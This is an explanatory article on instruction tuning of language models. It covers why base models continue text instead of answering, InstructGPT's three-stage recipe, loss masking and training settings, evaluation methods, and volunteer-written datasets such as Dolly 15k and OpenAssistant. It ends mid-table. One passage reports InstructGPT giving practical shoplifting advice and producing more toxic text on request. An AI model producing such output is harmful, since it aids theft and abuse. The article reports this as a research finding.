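# Instruction tuning of pretrained language models: why base models need it and how the training data is made

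## Why a pretrained model does not follow instructions

Instruction tuning is one of the stages by which companies turn a language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trains it on pairs of a request and a good response, so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing the text. A model is called a base model before instruction tuning and an instruct model after it, usually with further training on top. Most people have only used instruct models, so a base model's behaviour can surprise them.

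### Tokens and the next-token objective

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, most of which are whole words and the rest parts of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. An algorithm called byte-pair encoding chooses them by frequency, so a common word gets its own token and a rare one is made up of several.

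Pretraining, the long first stage, runs over trillions of these tokens. Most companies disclose little about where the text comes from, but the research institute Ai2 built and released Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens. According to Barolo, 85.3% of it is web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public internet. Developers typically add code, books, academic papers and Wikipedia.

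The training task is the same at every point in all this text: given the tokens so far, predict the next one. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works through the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". After "The quick brown fox", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training nudges the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that "jumps" gets a higher one. Then it does the same for "over", and so on. The error that training tries to make small is

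Loss = − Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after seeing everything before it. If the model was certain of the right token, that position adds nothing to the loss. If it was guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens, the position adds about 10.4. To write text, the model produces one token, attaches it to the end and predicts again.

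This next-token objective is enough to teach a model a great deal. A model that continues "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" gets a lower loss than one that doesn't. Patel points out that a good base model can write a whole article on Florida's alligators from an opening sentence that lists what the article covers. But the formula has no term for a user or for whether a request was answered.

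### A request is more text to continue

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, quoted by the blogger Willison (2023), points out that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" into a language model is really asking which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed across the public text of English. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer both to that question and to the question of who first walked on the Moon, so the difference is easy to miss.

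A base model may respond to an instruction by continuing the text instead of doing what the instruction asks. On the web, a request is sometimes followed by an answer, but in exam papers, worksheets and lists of essay topics it is followed by another request. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, an OpenAI announcement from January 2022, gives an example from GPT-3, the company's base model of 175 billion weights. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 returned "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." and then three similar requests, about relativity, the big bang and evolution. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives another example, from early work with GPT. The prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road.", which is a good continuation in English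 but not a translation.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, gives more examples of GPT-3 failing to follow instructions. One prompt asked for a shopping list and then gave a recipe that broke off at the instruction to sprinkle on the remaining cheese. GPT-3 continued the recipe with the oven temperature and baking time. Another prompt showed some code and asked what a certain list in it was for, and GPT-3 wrote four answer options lettered A to D, as if setting a test. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it was. They note that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. For a base model, the answer seems to be one of several likely continuations, so whether the model produces it is partly luck.

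Larger and newer base models still do this. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with more than twice as many weights as GPT-3. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it wrote "George W. Bush" and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The answer is correct, but the text reads like a fragment of an article about 2006. Instruct models made from such base models respond in the form of an answer.

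### Unhelpful and harmful are separate complaints

Jurafsky and Martin divide the trouble with base models in two. Base models are not helpful enough, and they can be harmful.

A base model's trouble with instructions goes beyond format. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that even when a base model produces an answer, it should not be treated as an attempt at a correct one. Good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistakes. A base model that meets "Question" and then "Answer" may therefore continue with a wrong option and a note on why it is wrong, which fits its training objective. Chan and colleagues found such passages in an open pretraining collection, including one on a common mistake in applying supply and demand. Cleaning up the data would not remove the problem, because a careful editor would keep these passages.

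The second complaint is that a model trained to continue internet text can also produce the kinds of abusive, false and dangerous text found there. Jurafsky and Martin cite experiments in which innocent prompts led to hateful output.

Early evidence suggests that training a model to follow instructions does not also make it harmless. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the instruct model they had made from it, how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 produced more questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical shoplifting advice. The training had made the model more helpful but, on this prompt, also more harmful, partly because the people who produced the training data had been told to put helpfulness first. In tests of toxic language, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked for respectful text,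 about as toxic when given no such instruction, and much more toxic when asked for offensive text.

### What a prompt can already repair

A user can get an answer from a base model without training it further, for example by rewriting the request as the beginning of a document that would contain the answer. Patel suggests that someone who wants an essay should not ask for one but type a first line that announces its length and topic, and let the model finish.

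The other way is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model continues the pattern, without any change to its weights. Kevin Lacker, an early tester of GPT-3, did this in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He started each session with a list of questions and answers, including one about life expectancy in the United States. Each question was on a line beginning "Q:" and each answer on a line beginning "A:". After several such pairs, the most likely text to follow a new question is an answer to it.

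Ouyang and colleagues tested how much a prompt could improve GPT-3's ability to follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the opening text that worked best, and the better of the two results was used as a baseline. Human judges preferred InstructGPT's output to that of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to that of GPT-3 with the chosen prompt 71% of the time. The prompt therefore closed part of the gap but left most of it. The judges also favoured InstructGPT by a similar margin on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, presumably in a style that suited a base model.

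A base model can often do a task already, so instruction tuning is needed mainly to make it respond dependably to a bare request by carrying it out. Until it does, every user has to be something of an expert in arranging text to prompt the model.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is old by now, and far weaker than current models, but most later work starts from its recipe. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, and trained GPT-3 in three stages:

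1. The contractors wrote good responses to requests, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations. This is the instruction tuning proper. It used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned from about 33,000 prompts to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. The model from the first stage wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) raised the probability of responses that scored well. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its first-stage version.

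Stages two and three together are reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. People rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably because they had learned that such prompts didn't work, so at the start the contractors had to write their own.

The paper is best known for finding that contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. A separate group who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This largely addresses the concern that the contractors favored a model trained on their own work, but both groups came from the same two vendors and judged responses to requests from one company's customers.

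How much of this did the first stage do on its own? In the human ratings the order was plain GPT-3, then GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, then the supervised model, then the model after reinforcement learning. Training on demonstrations alone thus beat the best prompt the researchers could find. Yet the full 175-billion InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against the supervised model of the same size, so the later stages added a good deal. On narrower measures the split varies a lot, as the scores OpenAI published show:

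| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised stage only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up facts when it should use only the given text (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity when asked to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

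The supervised stage produced about three quarters of the improvement in suitability, nearly all of the improvement in toxicity, and none of the improvement on TruthfulQA. The supervised model made up facts less often than the finished model, so later training reversed some of that improvement. The toxicity result may overstate the benefit of the supervised stage, because Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model scored well partly by writing very short or broken responses.

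The supervised stage also took very little computing. For the largest model it used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total calculation), a little over a thousandth of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Reinforcement learning used 60. OpenAI inferred from these small numbers that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, a claim researchers have argued over ever since.

### Where the step sits today

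Developers have since added stages before and after instruction tuning. Chan and colleagues describe the usual order. Pretraining comes first and often ends with a separate stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller amount of better text, much of it mathematics or code. Some of that text now takes the form of instructions and responses, which has made base models more flexible. Instruction tuning follows, and then preference training, in which the model learns from judgements of which of two or more responses is better. Developers can do this with RLHF or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. Many then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the model for correct ones.

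Instruction tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't have to. Chan and colleagues point to 2025 work by the Chinese company DeepSeek that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding correct answers. Instruction tuning is the usual way to make a base model do as it is asked, and it has always been the cheap way, but it is no longer the only one.

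## The training step and how its result is tested

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but developers train the model on instruction-response pairs and change which tokens count towards the loss.

### One pair through training

Before training, a program joins each instruction and its response into one text using a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the usual roles: the user, whose turns hold the person's messages, the assistant, whose turns hold the replies, and an optional system role, whose turn comes first and holds background from the developer, such as the date or an instruction to talk like a pirate. If the instruction is "What is the capital of France?" and the response is "Paris.", the text becomes a marker that opens the user's turn,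 the question, a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, "Paris.", and a closing marker.

A tokeniser then splits this text into tokens, and the markers usually get their own tokens. Each model family has its own markers. Lambert warns in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training that even a minor mismatch between template and tokeniser can break training.

The markers keep the turns apart, and the assistant marker also cues a good answer. Chan and colleagues point out that this marker should be absent from pretraining text, and that a successful response always follows it in the tuning data. This makes it a dependable cue, unlike the word "Answer" in a textbook.

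Next, the model predicts each token in the sequence from the ones before it, as in pretraining. Loss masking leaves the instruction tokens out of the error. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, writes this as a mask with a 1 for each token that counts and a 0 for each token that doesn't. The tokens with a 0 stay in the context. The model therefore still predicts "Paris" from the question, but pays no penalty for failing to predict the question itself. For one pair the loss is

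Loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(rₜ | instruction, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where n is the number of response tokens, rₜ is the response token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after the instruction and the correct earlier response tokens.

Suppose the response has three tokens ("Paris", the full stop and the end-of-turn marker), and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 1.609, 0.693 and 2.303, and the loss is their mean, about 1.54. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.14. The chance that the model writes exactly this response is the product of the three probabilities, which rises from 1% to about 65%.

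The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is a gradient step. A single step on a single pair changes very little, so real training averages over a batch of pairs and takes many steps. The push towards each correct token is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave it, so it is strongest where the model did worst. In the example, the end-of-turn marker gets a push of 0.9 and the full stop 0.5. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports the same pattern in long mathematical responses, where a minority of tokens with high loss provides most of the training signal, while routine steps such as "3 + 2 = 5" have a low loss and add little.

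The end-of-turn marker has to be among the response tokens because generation normally stops when the model produces it. A model that gives it a low probability may answer the question correctly and then keep writing. RLHF Book shows this with a small exercise that trains a base model with about a billion weights on human-written examples. At the start the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed markers. After a few hundred steps it gives short answers and stops.

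When a training conversation has several assistant turns, some developers compute the loss on all of them. Others compute it only on the last one and treat everything before it as context.

### Whether to train on the instruction as well

Most developers mask the instruction completely, since the model needs to learn to respond to instructions rather than write them. They could instead give instruction tokens a weight between 0 (full masking) and 1 (the same as response tokens). OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered this setting, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024.

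Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried ten weights on two Llama models and three versions of Alpaca, a dataset whose responses came from an OpenAI model. The weight mattered in the version whose responses were, on average, less than a tenth as long as the instructions. For that version, their fitted curve put the best overall weight at about 0.24, but on tests that call for long answers, a weight near 1 beat full masking by around 20 percentage points. They found no significant effect in the other two versions, where responses were longer than instructions. Their statistical model did not fit those two cases properly, so this is fairly weak evidence that the weight makes no difference.

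According to OpenAI's documentation, a small weight could stabilise training when responses are short, but Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that the loss fluctuated more at small weights than at zero. They attributed the benefit to regularisation, meaning that the extra task keeps the model from fitting the training responses too closely.

A second experiment, in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It compared full masking with a loss on everything except the template markers. Including the instructions in the loss helped most when they were long and the responses short, or when there were few examples. With one dataset of 13,533 examples, it raised the share of comparisons the model won against an older OpenAI model from 4.4% to 9.8%. With LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the share stayed at 33%, so a small dataset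 does not guarantee a benefit. Models trained on the instructions had a higher loss on the training data but a lower one on new data, and their outputs resembled the training examples less.

Part of the gain from training on the instructions as well as the responses came from avoiding a drop in the model's existing abilities. Before tuning, Llama 2 7B averaged 49.3 on 18 standard language tasks. Tuning it on 2,996 examples with full masking, which trains only on the responses, lowered the average to 46.6, while training on the instructions too kept it at 49.0.

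Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weight on the response as well, and trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets. The usual setting, 0 for the instruction and 1 for the response, did not give the best average score for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best settings usually had a low to moderate weight on the instruction and a moderate to high weight on the response. Their average gain over the usual setting was 6.6%, but this overstates what a developer could expect, because they were each the best of 35 settings, chosen on the same tests that measured the gain.

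Chatterjee and colleagues also disagree with the earlier papers about when instruction loss helps. They found that higher instruction weights worked better on data whose responses were longer relative to the instructions. But that correlation comes from only three datasets, while Shi and colleagues used fourteen, so the earlier finding looks more reliable. Full masking is a sensible default, but a developer whose data has very short responses has good reason to try some weight on the instructions.

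According to *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), masking also improves privacy by making it harder, though still possible, to extract the training instructions almost word for word from the finished model.

### Learning rate, packing, epochs and mixtures

The learning rate sets how far each gradient step moves the weights. According to RLHF Book, the rate is typically 10 to 100 times lower in instruction tuning than in pretraining, because the datasets are small and the model is already good. Ai2 trained its OLMo 2 models with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning, where it also used much smaller batches of 256 prompts.

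Ai2 used a higher learning rate for the later Olmo 3, between 5 and 8 × 10⁻⁵, partly because of packing. Many training pairs are far shorter than the model's maximum sequence length, so packing puts several into each sequence. Each step then averages over more useful tokens, which makes its direction less noisy and allows a larger step.

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. Developers tend to repeat small datasets more often than large ones. Chatterjee and colleagues used one epoch for 150,000 examples, two for 52,000 and five for LIMA. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that repetition helped only up to a point when models were tuned on data from four business customers. With 5,000 examples, the loss on examples kept out of training was lowest at about two epochs and rose after that in every run. Replacing repeated training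 on 5,000 examples with training on 10,000 fresh ones, while keeping the total amount of training the same, lowered the loss by 16% on average.

A general-purpose tuning set mixes many datasets, such as mathematics, code and everyday chat, and the proportions influence what the model gets good at. Measuring those proportions by number of examples can be misleading. If the loss is a mean over all response tokens in the dataset, as Chatterjee and colleagues write it, one 1,000-token solution carries as much weight as a hundred 10-token answers. A developer can change the balance by dropping examples from a large dataset or repeating examples from a small one.

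There doesn't seem to be a formula for the right mixture. Lambert describes developers working by trial and error. They add a dataset, check the test scores, and then see how much data they can remove without losing performance. Where the scores are poor, they make new data for that skill. The mixtures have also grown, from about 300 million tokens for Tülu 3, a 2024 model from Ai2, to about 20 billion a year later for Olmo 3's reasoning models.

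### Continued pretraining, LoRA and single-task fine-tuning

People use "fine-tuning" for several things besides instruction tuning. One is continued pretraining, in which the developer trains an existing model on more ordinary text, often from a particular field such as medicine. Every token counts towards the loss, and there are no instructions. The model gets better at predicting that kind of text, but the objective doesn't teach it to answer requests.

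LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning and can be used for instruction tuning. Jurafsky and Martin class it as parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The developer freezes the pretrained weights and trains only pairs of small matrices, and the product of each pair is added to the frozen weights as a correction. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement in loss that full fine-tuning did, while training between 3% and 13% as many weights. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons, though LoRA's disadvantage was small. LoRA also needed a learning rate about 33 times higher, so it is easy to set the wrong rate when switching between the two methods.

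Single-task fine-tuning trains a model for one job. The older form adds a new output layer for that job, for example to sort reviews into positive and negative, and uses a loss specific to it. Today a developer can also use instruction-response pairs and the same loss as above. Single-task fine-tuning then differs from instruction tuning only in the range of tasks in the data, but this difference has large effects. When O'Neill and colleagues tuned models on one customer's task, scores on all the other customers' tasks fell by 0.05 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also got worse at following instructions in general, which they had done well before. Training on a wide range of tasks is meant to improve both performance on other tasks and general instruction following.

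### Switching the chat template off

During tuning, the good responses the model sees always follow the assistant marker, so some of what it learns could depend on the marker being there. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested this with prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. Maczan ran eight open instruct models of one to nine billion weights, with and without their chat templates, and compared them with the matching base models. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the answers for disclaimers, such as "I'm just an AI", and for claims of experience, such as "I feel".

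| Share of answers | Base model | Instruct model without template | Instruct model with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The template shifted the answers of all eight instruct models in the same direction. For example, when asked "What does it feel like to be you?", Gemma 2 9B replied that it had no feelings when the template was used, but wrote about "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" without it.

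The disclaimers come partly from the tuned weights and partly from the template. Even without a template, instruct models disclaimed 24 percentage points more often than base models, and the template added another 17 points. Claims of experience, however, were most common in instruct models without the template. Perhaps tuning makes models more inclined to talk about themselves, and the template then determines whether they make disclaimers or claim experience.

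In three of the models, Maczan also looked for a direction in the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) that is associated with disclaiming. Adding this direction to Gemma without its template raised the disclaimer rate from 52% to 75%, the same rate as with the template. Removing the direction when the template was used lowered the rate in all three models. But in Qwen, a random direction of the same size also shifted the rate by 25 percentage points, so the evidence for that model is less clear. The study used only ten prompts of each kind and no large models.

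It would still be unwise to treat an instruct model's description of itself as fact, since a change in formatting can alter it. Formatting also matters in ordinary testing, because an instruct model without its template behaves like something between a base model and the product people use. A test that omits the template therefore measures this intermediate behavior rather than the product's.

### Testing on unseen tasks

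The test of a tuned model that takes the least work is to compute its loss on pairs kept out of training. O'Neill and colleagues found that this works reasonably well for choosing between runs that differ only in learning rate and batch size, where a lower loss went with better answers. Loss was unreliable for comparing model families or epochs. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but gave worse answers. After the second epoch, the loss rose by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks while the judged quality of the answers held steady or improved.

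A deeper problem with testing on more pairs from the same source is that correct answers may not show that the model can follow instructions. A model trained on thousands of film reviews may label a new one correctly only because it has learned to label reviews. Researchers therefore test the model on an unseen task, which is a kind of task absent from the tuning data. If tuning improves the model's performance there, its ability to follow instructions has generalised.

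Leaving one dataset out of training and testing on it can be a very poor test of whether a model can do new tasks, because other datasets in the training data may cover the same task. Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of about 1,600 tasks with written instructions, contains 25 datasets for textual entailment, according to Jurafsky and Martin. In textual entailment, the model has to decide whether one statement follows from another. For instance, if Jimmy Smith played college football at the University of Colorado, the university must have a college football team. A researcher who holds out one of these datasets still trains the model on the other 24, so the test covers one of the most heavily practised tasks in the collection.

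To test a model on unseen tasks, researchers group the datasets by type of task and hold out whole groups, or clusters. Super-NaturalInstructions has 76 clusters. To test entailment, for example, they remove all 25 entailment datasets, tune the model on the rest, and then test it on the ones they removed. The same procedure works for other clusters, such as sentiment analysis. Grouping also lets researchers use the same measure of success for every dataset in a cluster.

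Grouping tasks into clusters doesn't make a test task completely new to the model. Somebody has to decide which tasks are similar, and skills can carry over from one cluster to another. "Unseen" also means only that the task was left out of the tuning data. The task may have appeared in the pretraining data, which is more likely now that mid-training often includes instructions and responses. In the process Lambert describes, developers write new data for the skills where a model scores badly, so they are no longer testing it on unseen tasks.

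### Scoring the answers

A program can easily check the output when a task has a single correct label, but free text is harder to score. An older method for free text is ROUGE-L, which compares the model's output with a reference answer written in advance. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Dividing the length of that series by the length of the output gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

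ROUGE-L takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it measures shared wording, not meaning. If the reference is "the meeting is on Friday", the output "the meeting is not on Friday" scores 0.91 because it contains all five reference words in order, while the correct answer "It takes place Friday" scores 0.22. ROUGE-L is most useful when a good answer can be worded in only a few ways, and least useful for open questions to an assistant.

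IFEval, a 2023 test, needs no reference answers because it uses instructions that a program can verify, such as to write a minimum number of words or include a keyword. The strict score is the share of prompts for which the response meets every such requirement. The result is objective because no human or AI judges the responses. But the program checks only the form of a response, not its quality, so a 400-word answer full of errors passes a 400-word requirement. A program also can't check most of what people want from an assistant in this way.

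IFEval can still reveal damage that a developer would miss by testing only the task the model was tuned for. When O'Neill and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on one customer's data, its IFEval score was 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Across their experiments, scores on the trained task generally held up or improved over the same period.

Preference judging comes closest to measuring what users care about. A person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same request, and a model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. AlpacaEval does this with 805 prompts and an AI judge. A related test, MT-Bench, has an AI judge rate answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. Both can account for qualities that a simple program can't check, such as clarity and relevance.

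The result then depends partly on the judge's preferences. Huerta-Enochian and Ko report that on AlpacaEval's own test of judges, GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators 71% of the time and two other models about 65%, where guessing would give about 50%. Newer judges may do better. Judges also tend to favour longer answers, whether or not the extra length is useful. A win rate is also hard to interpret unless the reader knows which model it was measured against. Shi and colleagues report that Llama 2 Chat won 79% of its comparisons against an older OpenAI model in the first version of AlpacaEval, but 6% against GPT-4 in the second.

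Which tuned model scores best can depend on which of these tests is used. Chatterjee and colleagues found that models trained with a weight below 0.4 on the response tokens usually scored best on IFEval, while those trained with a weight of 0.6 or above more often scored best on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

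## Data written by volunteers

OpenAI paid contractors to write InstructGPT's demonstrations and did not release the data. In 2023, others who wanted similar data asked people to write it for little or no pay.

Three large projects collected instruction data from volunteers, for different reasons. The organisers of OpenAssistant, an open-source effort to build a chatbot, wanted to open up research that only a few companies had the data to do (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, ran the Aya project to collect instruction data in languages other than English. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) found that almost no such data existed. Databricks, a data software company, wanted data that it could legally use in a commercial model.

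| | OpenAssistant Conversations | Aya Dataset | Dolly 15k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | More than 13,500 volunteers | 2,997 registered volunteers in 119 countries | Thousands of Databricks employees |
| Size | 161,443 messages | 204,114 pairs | About 15,000 records |
| Languages | 35 | 65 | English only |
| Checks on quality | Labels, rankings and moderators | Editing and peer review | Very few before release |

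### A contest at Databricks

In March 2023 Databricks released Dolly, an instruct model with 6 billion weights. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reported that the training took 30 minutes on one machine. According to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023), people most often asked whether they could use the model commercially, and the answer was "probably not!" because Dolly was trained on the OpenAI model's responses in Alpaca, and OpenAI's terms of service don't allow customers to build competing models from its output.

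Databricks therefore needed responses from people. It took its target from InstructGPT, whose supervised stage had used about 13,000 prompts. The company had more than 5,000 employees, but they were busy, so it set up a contest with a nightly leaderboard and prizes for the top 20 contributors. According to *Free Dolly*, the organisers doubted that they would reach 10,000 records, but they had more than 15,000 within a week.

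Each record belongs to one of eight categories:

- open questions, such as why people like comedy films
- closed questions, which the writer answers from a supplied passage alone
- extracting facts from a Wikipedia passage
- summarising a Wikipedia passage
- brainstorming, for example about what to do with friends at the weekend
- classification, such as sorting items into animals, minerals and vegetables
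- creative writing, including poems and love letters
- anything else the writer wanted to contribute

Databricks told the writers to use no web source except Wikipedia and no generative AI. Halfway through, it also let them answer colleagues' questions, as long as they reworded the question and could expect to answer it correctly. Databricks kept the instructions for each category short so that many people would finish the task. It warns in the dataset's description that this may have made the records less consistent.

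The warning was fair, because after the release Databricks had to remove records whose instruction and response were identical. A second reader would have caught this at once, so it seems that many records never had a second reader. Argilla's *Curate an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning* describes a separate clean-up that users of Argilla's data-labelling software started.

Employees are volunteers only in a looser sense. Databricks invited them to take part, but it was also their employer, offered prizes, and wanted the data for its own business. It isn't clear how many accepted. The announcement credits more than 5,000 authors, roughly the whole workforce, while the dataset's description says "thousands". If 5,000 people took part, they wrote about three records each on average.

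The licence solved the original problem. Anyone can use or change Dolly 15k and sell products built on it, provided they give credit and share adapted versions of the data on the same terms. Databricks trained a second Dolly on the data, starting from a 12-billion-weight base model called Pythia. The company says in its description, *dolly-v2-12b*, that this was "not a state-of-the-art model" but that it followed instructions surprisingly well for a model made from that base.

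### OpenAssistant's conversation trees

OpenAssistant collected whole conversations and stored them as trees. The root of each tree is an opening prompt. Its children are replies that different volunteers wrote in the role of the assistant, the children of those replies are follow-up messages in the role of the user, and so on. Any path down from the root is a thread, which can serve as a training conversation.

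Kilcher and colleagues list a target of nine messages per tree, with at most two replies to any message and one follow-up to each assistant reply. One opening prompt, two replies, a follow-up to each reply and two replies to each follow-up make nine. This tree contains four conversations of four messages each, which would take 16 messages if people wrote them separately. Three of its messages have two alternative replies, which volunteers can rank to produce data for preference training. However, the conversations are less varied than separate ones would be, because all four open with the same prompt.

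The platform split the work into single tasks, so no volunteer had to write a whole conversation. The tasks were writing an opening prompt, replying as the assistant, replying as the user, labelling a message, and ranking competing replies. People could pick a type of task or take a random one, weighted towards what the project needed most. If someone left, the project kept everything they had finished and another person continued the conversation. Volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks.

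The volunteers liked writing opening prompts so much that the project couldn't use them all. It chose which prompts to continue by lottery and capped how many conversation trees could be active at once. When the team released the data, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees were still waiting in the lottery and consisted of one prompt with no reply. Only 10,968 trees were complete, with a total of 92,365 messages, or about 8.4 per tree. The full count of 161,443 messages therefore overstates the amount of usable training data, because nearly a third are prompts without a response, which are no use for instruction tuning until someone answers them. Another 8,576 messages are synthetic.

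Each new tree started in the review state, where three volunteers labelled its opening prompt. If they found spam or unsuitable content, the platform aborted the tree and removed it from the dataset. This check mattered more than any later one, because several dozen tasks could depend on a single opening prompt. A tree that passed entered the growing state, in which the platform handed out tasks for replies, labels and rankings until the tree reached its full size. Moderators could halt a tree by hand at any time. The platform also halted a tree automatically if more than 25 people had skipped replying to a message, presumably because nobody was able or willing to answer it.

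### Labels, points and moderators

A volunteer who labelled a message first decided whether it was spam. They then checked it against the guidelines, noting whether it was in the wrong language, revealed personal information, or contained hate speech or sexual content. They also rated its quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness on five-point scales. If several people marked a message as spam, the platform removed it without further review. Human moderators reviewed messages that people had flagged for breaking the guidelines.

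The platform gave volunteers points for each task, with more for writing an assistant reply than a prompt because a good reply often took some research. Many of these points came later and depended on how others judged the work. A reply earned more if people ranked it highly, and its author could lose points if they marked it as spam. The points fed daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Moderators also had a leaderboard called the Trollboard, which ranked volunteers by the negative labels, reports and downvotes on their work. It helped the few moderators quickly find the most likely troublemakers among thousands of volunteers.

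Kilcher and colleagues checked the moderation with Detoxify, a program that estimates how toxic a text is. They compared 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 that remained. The deleted messages averaged 2.0% for obscenity, against 0.6% for the others, and 1.4% for sexually explicit content, against 0.2%. So the moderators removed worse text than they kept. The deleted messages' scores are still low, probably because many had other faults, such as factual errors or bad grammar, or were replies to deleted messages. The comparison can't show how many bad messages the moderators missed.

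Copying from ChatGPT was harder to stop. The guidelines forbade it, moderators banned people they caught, and the team searched the data for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". This search could only catch text that was pasted without careful editing, and Kilcher and colleagues accept that some ChatGPT text probably remains. That slightly weakens the dataset's main selling point, which is that people wrote the text.

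### Merging rankings that disagree

Three volunteers ranked each set of competing replies. The guidelines told them to rank correct answers first, admissions of not knowing next and wrong answers last, and not to reward length. The volunteers still disagreed, so OpenAssistant combined their rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987.

Suppose two volunteers rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. The method first counts how many volunteers prefer each reply to each of the others. All three put both A and B above C, and two of the three put A above B. The method then accepts these preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Here it accepts A over C, B over C and A over B, and skips the single vote for B over A, so the merged order is A, B, C.

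The skipping matters when the majorities form a circle, for example when most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The method then drops the weakest of the three preferences. This may not have happened often. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list, a message has at most two replies, and with two replies and three voters the method is just a majority vote. But the team changed the settings during collection, so some messages may have had more replies.

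### Models trained on the conversations

The OpenAssistant team tuned several base models on the data and compared them with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The table shows their average score on seven standard language tasks, their rating from an AI judge, and the share of problems they solved in HumanEval, a coding test.

| Model | Language tasks | Judge's rating | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
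| Pythia 12B, base | 60.33 | – | – |
| Pythia 12B, tuned | 60.28 | 997 | 10% |
| Falcon 40B, base | 72.29 | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, tuned on top-ranked threads | 74.04 | 1192 | 9% |
| Falcon 40B, tuned on a mixture of datasets | 74.40 | 1053 | 13% |
| LLaMA 65B, base | 67.24 | – | – |
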